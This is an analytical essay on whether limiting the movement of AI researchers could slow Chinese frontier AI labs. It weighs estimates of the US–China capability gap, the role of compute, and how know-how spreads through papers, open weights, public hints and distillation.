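# Could limiting researcher mobility slow a rival's frontier AI progress?

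## What would it mean to slow a rival by limiting researcher movement?

A mobility control is any rule that limits where researchers may study, work or travel, or that restricts their access to secrets because of their nationality. The United States and China both apply such rules to people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). One reason is that researchers carry know-how with them, so keeping them away from a rival's laboratories might delay the rival's progress. Whether it would, and by how much, depends on how much knowledge about AI travels with people and how the rest spreads.

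### The labs and the rival

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain their own model families. This makes controls on researcher movement harder to design, because a technique that reaches any one of these firms can spread to the rest as staff change jobs inside China, where American rules on movement have little force.

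Discussions of the subject usually treat China as the rival because its labs are the closest behind the American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best Chinese model with downloadable parameters about three months behind the best publicly available American model on 3 December 2026.

China can also restrict movement to protect its technology. In April 2026 it blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Singapore AI startup with Chinese roots, apparently because officials feared a transfer of advanced technology. In September, new border rules let the authorities stop some citizens from leaving over breaches of technology-export law. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which read the rules as a sign of how serious China is about keeping "key tech and technical knowledge"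 at home. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that the Chinese and American governments have each accused the other of stealing the capabilities of their technology.

### What there is to learn, and how it travels

Codified knowledge is know-how recorded in papers, code, model weights or documents, and anyone who has the file can copy it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and pass on mainly by working together.

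Training a large model takes both written and tacit knowledge. Engineers run thousands of chips for weeks and watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text and should drift downwards. They can put the size of the network, the mix of data and the learning rate (how far each step changes the model's parameters) into a paper. If the loss jumps on the nineteenth day, the cause may be a faulty chip, corrupt text or a learning rate too high for a model of this size. The jump may also be minor, in which case the loss will come back down without help. Stopping wastes expensive chip time, and so does carrying on with a broken run. An engineer who has lived through a dozen such jumps has a fair idea of what to check first, and that judgement is tacit.

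Codified knowledge can still be secret. If engineers log every failure and its fix, they have codified some of their judgement, but the lab can keep the log private. A departing employee may therefore take both skill that took years to build and secrets that would fit in a sentence, such as which of five promising ideas worked at full scale. Some know-how also belongs to groups. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together. One person who leaves can take only part of that.

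Know-how reaches a rival by five main routes:

- Researchers publish papers, which anyone can read.
- Companies release open weights, a model's trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and build on.
- A lab can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Spies, hackers or disloyal employees can steal files that the owner never meant to release.
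- People can move, and a researcher who changes employer or goes home brings along what he or she has learned.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, adds two looser channels. Researchers at different labs gossip, and news that something works can be enough to start others looking for it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), several labs followed within months. The routes also overlap. Microsoft has co-written at least 92 important papers with Chinese organisations since 2018, according to figures in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), and co-authors can teach each other a good deal that never gets into the paper, even if neither changes jobs.

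Mobility controls restrict where researchers can go and some of what they share informally, but they don't stop a rival from reading papers, downloading models or training its own model on another model's outputs (distillation).

### Four kinds of control

Governments and labs can interfere with movement at four points, and the flow they hope to cut differs each time.

1. Refusing entry to students and workers. The target here is the round trip, in which someone arrives, learns and goes home as a returnee (a researcher who studied or worked abroad and went back). Beginning in 2018 the United States restricted some student visas and debated an outright ban on Chinese students, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, recount. Visa trouble also affects people who are already in the country: many Chinese researchers say they are wary of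 leaving it, according to the article in The Star, for fear that American officials will not let them back in.

2. Stopping people from leaving for a rival. This applies to someone who already has the know-how, and its purpose is to keep current secrets from walking out of the door. It could take the form of a contract that bars work for a competitor for some months, or of a law that requires a licence to work for a foreign lab.

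3. Limiting access inside a lab by nationality. The researcher keeps the job but may not see certain code, weights or results, so that a later departure would give less away. An American licence rule of June 2026 on two Anthropic models worked partly like this, because it covered foreign persons inside the United States. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that labs should vet staff according to risk, which would let them go on recruiting the best researchers from abroad.

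4. A rival's own exit bans. Beijing has long limited private trips by senior officials and by state executives with access to confidential information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). By late September 2026 leading AI researchers at private firms needed permission from the central authorities even for short private trips, as the Slovenian magazine Monitor reported in *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*. The flow that China wants to cut is the outward one, of Chinese talent and Chinese methods.

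China's exit bans help its labs by keeping skilled people in them. But they also keep those people away from foreign conferences and visits, where they might have learned something useful, so the bans may have some of the same effect as American visa restrictions.

The four kinds also differ in timing. A limit on access or departures protects what a lab knows today, while refusing a student visa affects what someone might have done years later. Sheehan and Zhuang give the example of Yang Zhilin, who finished his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua in 2015, earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. An American official hoping to prevent that by refusing him a visa would have had to act about eight years before the company existed.

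### Slowing a rival and widening a lead

Limiting researcher movement slows a rival if the rival reaches a given level of capability later than it would have without the limits. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so comparing the rival's lag before and after is not enough to measure their effect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the group's findings, puts the average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Nobody could attribute the extra month to a visa rule on that evidence, because the supply of chips and much else changed over the same period.

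A government that wants an advantage needs more than a slower rival. It needs a longer gap, in months, than it would otherwise have had, and a control can slow both sides. Suppose that without any control the leader would reach some level at date T_L and the rival at date T_R. The lead is then T_R − T_L. If the control delays the rival by d_R months and the leader by d_L months, the new lead is

(T_R + d_R) − (T_L + d_L),

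which differs from the old one by d_R − d_L. A control that costs the rival three months and the leader one adds two months to the lead. If the same control costs the leader four months, the lead shrinks by a month, even though the rival is slower than it would have been.

Which of the two quantities matters depends on the purpose. An official cares mostly about d_R if the goal is to gain time to repair vulnerable software before a rival has a model that can attack it, and about d_R − d_L if the goal is to keep American companies ahead. People arguing for mobility controls often switch between these aims, and evidence relevant to one may be useless for the other.

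Limiting researcher movement can also slow the leader, which is easy to overlook because people tend to picture know-how passing only from leader to follower. According to Epoch AI's essay, well-funded labs also copy from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their models, and researchers move in both directions. Limits on movement change the gap between the two sides only if they slow one more than the other.

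Restricting researcher movement can delay a rival only to a limited extent. Part of any gap is knowledge lag, the time the follower spends waiting for know-how to arrive or rediscovering it. The rest is implementation lag, the time the follower needs to turn known methods into a trained model, which depends largely on compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Even a lab that understood a competitor's methods on the day of release would have to train a new model, which takes three months in Epoch AI's illustration. Restricting movement mainly affects the knowledge lag, and for any one method it cannot add more than the time the follower would need to work the method out alone.

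Rediscovering a secret method can take little time. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew little more than the outline of its design. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team built a system that came fairly close within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. This is only one case, and the training run was small enough for a university to afford. A method whose benefits appear only at enormous scale might take much longer to rediscover. Still, the case suggests that keeping a method secret delays a rival by months if the rival has able people and knows that a solution exists.

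### The steps the argument needs

The case for using mobility controls to gain a lead has four steps, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. People carry an important part of the know-how. If Chinese labs could get nearly everything from papers, open weights and the outputs of American models, keeping researchers apart would change little.
2. No other route replaces them soon. A returnee may be the first to bring a method home, but if a paper describing it appears five weeks later, stopping the returnee has bought five weeks.
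3. The control reaches them. An American visa rule has no hold on an engineer who trained entirely in China, and an access rule comes too late for one who left last year.
4. The cost at home is smaller than the effect abroad. In the notation above, d_R has to exceed d_L.

Yang's career shows how hard it is to satisfy all four at once. A visa refusal would certainly have affected him, but it is less clear what it would have denied China. He was the lead author of widely cited papers at Carnegie Mellon, which researchers in Beijing could read wherever he lived (though he might never have written them without his American co-authors). Reading papers could not have replaced his experience of working beside some of the field's most influential people, and the first step of the argument depends on how much that experience helped Moonshot.

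Nobody in 2015 could have known which student would found a leading AI company, so a visa policy strict enough to stop Yang would have turned away many of his contemporaries too. Most of them would have been a loss to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a sample of leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and the large majority were still at American institutions six years later.

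Restrictions can do harm at home much sooner than that. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the June 2026 licence rule held up Anthropic for two weeks before the company received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. That delay is about a seventh of the gap Raschka measured in December, although it may not have set back the underlying research by as much.

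## How far do Chinese labs trail American ones?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between six weeks and eight months behind the best American ones, and forecasts of how long they will take to catch up can be longer. Part of the spread reflects real differences across skills, since a Chinese model can be nearly level at coding and far behind at hacking. The rest comes from how researchers define the gap and which tests and models they choose. The size of the gap matters for mobility controls because two extra months would more than double a six-week gap but lengthen an eight-month gap by only a quarter.

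### Looking backward and looking forward

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "the gap". The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures are backward-looking because they require only scores and release dates, while a forward-looking figure requires a forecast.

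Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 points in January, 110 in April, 120 in July and 140 in October. In October the follower releases a model that scores 114. The leader scored 110 six months earlier and 120 three months earlier, so the backward-looking gap is between three and six months. If the leader improved evenly between April and July, it passed 114 about 4.8 months before October. Looking forward, the follower needs 26 more points to reach 140, which would take almost nine months at three points a month.

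Published figures often give only the low end of such a bracket. Raschka counts back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched or beat the follower's score. In the example, that is the July release, three months ago. Epoch AI looks for the last day the leader was no better than the follower, which gives the same result.

The alternative is to fit a trend line through each side's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines. If the follower is D points behind, the leader gains r_L points a month and the follower gains r_F, then

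backward-looking gap = D / r_L

forward-looking gap = D / r_F.

The two are equal only when both sides improve at the same pace. Trend lines use all the data and make it easier to see whether the gap is growing, which is why scaling01 prefers them. But they smooth over sudden changes of pace, and the answer depends on the shape of curve the analyst picks.

The gap also changes from day to day, dropping when the follower releases a model and then growing until the next release. Raschka found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. A gap measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average over all days.

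### Turning test results into one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An index combines many benchmarks into one score, and there are two main ways of doing it.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to rate students and questions on the same scale. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The probability p that a model solves a task is

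p = σ(capability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures, so a task counts as hard if only strong models solve it.

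CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek's model solves half.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar way but fits two numbers to each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope (how sharply scores rise as models improve). A benchmark that barely separates good models from mediocre ones therefore has little influence. Neither method requires every model to have been tested on every benchmark.

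In a hand-weighted index, people decide how much each benchmark counts. A popular example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. scaling01 says that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. The choice of index can greatly change the estimated lag. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's.

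Fitted indexes still depend on human judgement. Somebody chooses the benchmarks, and CAISI decided to give its five subject areas equal weight.

Some well-known figures give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. These percentages are hard to convert into months, especially on a test where the best models already score close to 100%. Under CAISI's formula, going from 90% to 95% on tasks of equal difficulty takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 68%.

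### The estimates

Epoch AI has the longest series, which compares the best American and Chinese models day by day from 2023 to December 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Most of the 2026 figures are for single models. CAISI reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model, released in June, on a par with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a slightly shorter lag of six months.

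Kimi K3 followed in July. Besides the bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months, scaling01 measured a gap of 6.1 months between the Chinese and American trend lines. scaling01 also forecast when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April and offered only to selected users. On the national trend, they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. On their own trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would match it in late December, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement. Counted from Kimi K3's release, the remaining wait was between five and eight months.

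That forecast already looks too long. In September, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that a new Z.ai model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. That ability had distinguished Mythos Preview from other models about five months earlier. "Strong capabilities" in one field is a looser standard than an equal score across many, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October, also outscored Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. scaling01 rates Fable 5 only one point below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale.

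Two more estimates cover only hacking. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older American models. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

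| Source | Date | What it compares | Method | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | Fitted index, average over days | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | Fitted index | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | Fitted index, average over days | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
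| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subject areas | Closest American equivalent | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Fitted index, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hand-weighted index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | Closest American equivalent | 4 to 7 months |
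| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | Fitted index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

The newest figure, Raschka's, probably understates how long China will need to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5.1 scores 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 scores 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). If Kimi K3.1 Pro would also score 166, gaining the remaining eight points would take about six months at the pace scaling01 measured for Z.ai, 16.2 points a year. That is twice Raschka's backward-looking figure.

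### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test is the largest source of disagreement about the gap. Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and the questions may end up in the training data. Held-out tests, which the evaluator keeps private, are harder to prepare for.

The measured gap can depend heavily on the choice of tests, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported, the model looked about equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, estimated a gap of eight months. The difference between the two estimates comes from a few tests. On a set of competition maths problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in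 another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern two months later. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On PortBench it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. All three models scored within a few points of each other on the public maths tests and on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. Those tests have become too easy to separate the best models. Their scores also depend on the set-up. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the maths problems, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

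Held-out tests deserve more weight here because a mobility control is meant to delay general ability, and scores on benchmarks that developers have prepared their models for are a poor guide to that. CAISI is a government body with an interest in the outcome, but it published the scores behind its conclusion, and Epoch AI has also noticed that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

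Which skills are tested matters almost as much. Moonshot reported results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, none of which covered hacking, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. A week after the announcement, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not get as far as running its own code on the target for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20.

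The gap tends to be wider on long tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of the task.

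A lag measured in months can understate the gap in capability. GLM-5.2's lag was four months because it performed like Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's tests and Mythos Preview 57%.

The definition of "caught up" can also change an estimate by months. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, yet the reported lag is four months. This is partly because Epoch AI uses a lenient test, under which an open model has caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated re-estimates. If the open model must have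 the higher score outright, the lag becomes six months.

The gap for open-weight models can differ from the gap for Chinese models, though the two are usually close because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. An American open-weight model could make the open-weight gap smaller than the Chinese one, as Meta's Llama models might have done in 2024. In December 2026, however, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese lab that sells access to a model before publishing the weights also looks slower than it is if its progress is dated by the weights. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports trying the model on 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. Measured from that day, Moonshot was about 52 days behind instead of 64.

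### Models the public has not seen

All these comparisons depend on models that an outsider can test or at least score. Labs finish a model some time before they release it, and American labs have held back some of their strongest ones. Let h_L be the number of months the leader waits between having a model and releasing it, and h_F the follower's wait. Then

true gap = public gap + h_L − h_F.

If both wait equally long, the public gap is right. If the leader waits longer, the true gap is larger.

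Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of h_L. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The public got its first comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. A comparison that counts only public releases therefore dates this level of ability about three and a half months late. scaling01 points out that the February version may not have been as good as the one Anthropic later described, so the true delay may have been shorter.

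Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but there are reasons to think they release them sooner after training. American labs test more thoroughly for safety, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the gap, and in mid-2026 they faced legal uncertainty over releasing models with dangerous abilities. In July scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September, had already finished training. If so, Raschka's three-month gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro becomes about four and a half months, minus however long Moonshot held its own model before release.

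The hidden part of the gap is especially relevant to mobility controls because a rival can hire someone who worked on an unreleased model, even though it cannot download the model or train on its answers.

### How much of the gap comes from compute

Chinese labs have far fewer chips than American ones. Epoch AI calculates in its April essay that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

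A rough calculation turns this into time. Call the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods "effective compute", and suppose it grows by a factor of g each year on both sides. A lab with k times less of it will reach any given level

log k / log g

years later. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If methods also become three times as efficient every year (an assumption, and a debatable one), g is 7.5. A tenfold disadvantage then costs about 14 months.

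A tenfold compute shortfall would imply a lag longer than any of the 2026 estimates, even after adding a few months for unreleased models. On these numbers, compute could account for the entire gap, and Chinese labs must be making up part of their disadvantage in some other way. If they had cut the effective shortfall from tenfold to threefold, the lag would be six and a half months, which is close to several of the measurements.

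Epoch AI reaches a similar view in an essay on how a lab short of chips could compensate. The lab could invent better methods than its richer rivals. Scarcity does encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek has developed well-regarded techniques for it. But labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with less compute can try fewer ideas, and some inventions help more in larger training runs. The lab could also copy its rivals. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not removed the need to find out what works. Training on the outputs of stronger models probably helps most. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that this narrows the compute gap several-fold but does not close it.

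Under the formula, a constant ratio of American to Chinese compute produces a constant lag, and the lag grows only if the ratio does. This answers the objection that such a large American advantage in chips should have widened the capability gap, which has stayed fairly steady for years. Epoch AI thinks the overall ratio hasn't changed much, though it has little data on total budgets, and the difference in compute for single training runs has grown somewhat.

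Compute is a weaker explanation for why the gap narrowed in mid-2026. AISI's range for the gap in hacking fell by two to three months, and Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap fell by about half, but there was no sign that China was catching up in chips. American labs were holding back strong models in the same period, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. Followers also have an easier job than leaders because they know which research direction works.

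Epoch AI expected in April that the gap would not narrow much over the next two or three years and might widen, as American companies fill new data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may already be growing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the contest between open and closed models will depend more on economics than on ability in the longer run, since revenue funds the next round of investment. Compute may also come to matter more, because labs with more chips can run more copies of their best models to help with research. Their lead could therefore grow even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

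## How does know-how reach a rival when nobody moves?

Much of what Chinese labs borrow to make up for their shortage of compute can reach them without any researcher moving, through papers, open weights, public hints, distillation or theft. The more they get through these routes, and the sooner they get it, the less mobility controls can keep from them.

### Papers and technical reports

American labs once published their main methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and layers and the mix of training text. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out all of these, along with the hardware and the training method, and cited competition as one reason.

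*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that a lab's advantage depends on its training know-how, computing infrastructure and the make-up of its data as well as on the size of its models. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to treat all of these as trade secrets.

American companies still publish benchmark scores, safety tests and research on narrower questions. Universities publish freely, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, releases the training data and code for its Olmo models. A reader in Beijing can use this material to learn how to train a good model, but not what the best American labs do differently.

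Methods can spread among Chinese labs even if no engineer changes jobs, because the labs disclose more about their best models and use each other's reports. For example, DeepSeek described its sparse attention method in a paper in December 2025. An ordinary transformer compares each new token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's method compares each new token with only a limited number of earlier ones. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Z.ai had adopted the method by April 2026 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

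American labs read the Chinese reports too. Luong credits Chinese labs with training and design advances that are now standard across the industry, and Epoch AI names two of DeepSeek's, a way to shrink the memory a model needs for long texts and an efficient form of reinforcement learning. American labs may now learn more from the methods Chinese labs publish than Chinese labs learn from the methods American labs publish.

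Even in a detailed report, authors seldom list the ideas that failed or explain how they rescued a training run that was going wrong. Readers also need experiments and chips to find out whether a method still helps in a larger model or alongside other changes.

### Open weights

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. A company that downloads someone else's base model can skip pretraining and compete on post-training.

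Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its March 2026 model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which had come out in January. Cursor promoted the model as its own work until developers noticed a Kimi identifier in the responses, as Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) recounts. It then acknowledged that it had started from Kimi. The base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, and Cursor supplied the rest.

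Cursor saved a quarter of the compute and also avoided needing to know how to pretrain a model with a trillion parameters. An engineer can read the network's architecture from the weights, but can't learn from them what text Moonshot used, how it kept the run stable, or what it tried and dropped. To get a better base model, Cursor would have to learn those things or wait for someone to release one.

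Open weights spread know-how almost instantly, but little of it now reaches China from the American frontier this way, because most of the top American models are closed. More did in the past. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek built some of the small versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama. Most of the know-how spread through open weights now passes between Chinese developers or from China to other countries. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on one popular download site. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to prominent American developers whose products run on Chinese open models.

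Open weights make it harder to slow China as a whole. A new developer in Shanghai can start close to the Chinese frontier without having trained a model. A control that hurt one Chinese lab would do little to China's overall position as long as another lab kept releasing its weights.

### Working from hints

Sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough to get outsiders working on it. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which several runners broke soon after Roger Bannister did.

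AlphaFold 2, the protein system that a small academic team nearly reproduced in seven months, is a fairly clean case of know-how spreading without anyone moving. DeepMind presented its results and outlined the design in late 2020. Outsiders knew that the system worked from a comparison of related protein sequences, used attention, and had a last stage that gave consistent answers however the protein was rotated. They did not know the exact architecture, what errors the training penalised or which training tricks DeepMind had used. The team built its version, RoseTTAFold, from DeepMind's outline, and the papers on both systems came out on the same day, 15 July 2021.

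Some of RoseTTAFold's ten-point shortfall in accuracy may come from its smaller training run, which Epoch AI estimates used about half as much compute as DeepMind's. The rest presumably came from details that the team had to guess. So the team could reproduce most of the result from an outline, and DeepMind's paper then supplied the missing details.

The reasoning model o1 is a more important case, but a messier one. OpenAI kept the raw chains of thought hidden, but gave large hints about its method when it announced the model on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in a long chain of thought, and that scores rose with both more training and more time to think. DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in maths and coding, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI thinks R1 took about a tenth of the training compute that o1 did, although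 its figure for o1 is a guess.

Those 130 days are only a rough measure of how long rediscovery took. OpenAI must have had the method working for some time before it announced o1, so DeepSeek's true lag was longer. But DeepSeek also had a head start, because it had published its own form of reinforcement learning in February 2024. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI has told a House committee that DeepSeek employees got round its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. If some of those outputs were used to train R1, the 130 days reflect copying as well as rediscovery.

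Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic was much faster, reproducing reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a well-equipped lab needed very little time to acquire the knowledge, and other labs spent most of their months on building and training. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both in San Francisco, where engineers change employers and talk to each other. Anthropic's speed may therefore have come more from what people passed on in person than from what a lab can work out from an announcement.

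A follower that catches up on one breakthrough can also fall behind again. R1 brought the best Chinese model within about three points of the best American one on Epoch AI's index. A chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, shows that the gap was back to about nine points by November 2025.

Hints work best when the discovery is visible in the product. Anyone who used o1 could see that it spent time thinking and performed better as a result. With a more efficient way of pretraining, outsiders might see only a good model, without being able to tell which of many changes had made it good.

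### Distillation

Distillation lets a lab copy some of what a stronger model can do without learning how its developer made it. The lab writes many prompts and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. The lab then discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce the good ones.

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v), training reduces

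loss = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text. An outsider then sees a single token y at each position and can reduce only −log p_S(y). After "The capital of Australia is", the full probabilities might show Canberra at 97% and Sydney at 2%, while the text shows just "Canberra". The outsider learns less from each token and needs more of them.

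DeepSeek showed how well this can work by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples total about four billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. Epoch AI lists the results by model size. AIME is a hard school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

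| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine-tenths of the teacher's scores. The size gap between it and R1 is also larger than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but barely a third on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can learn a narrow skill, but it can't hold much broad knowledge or solve many of the hardest problems.

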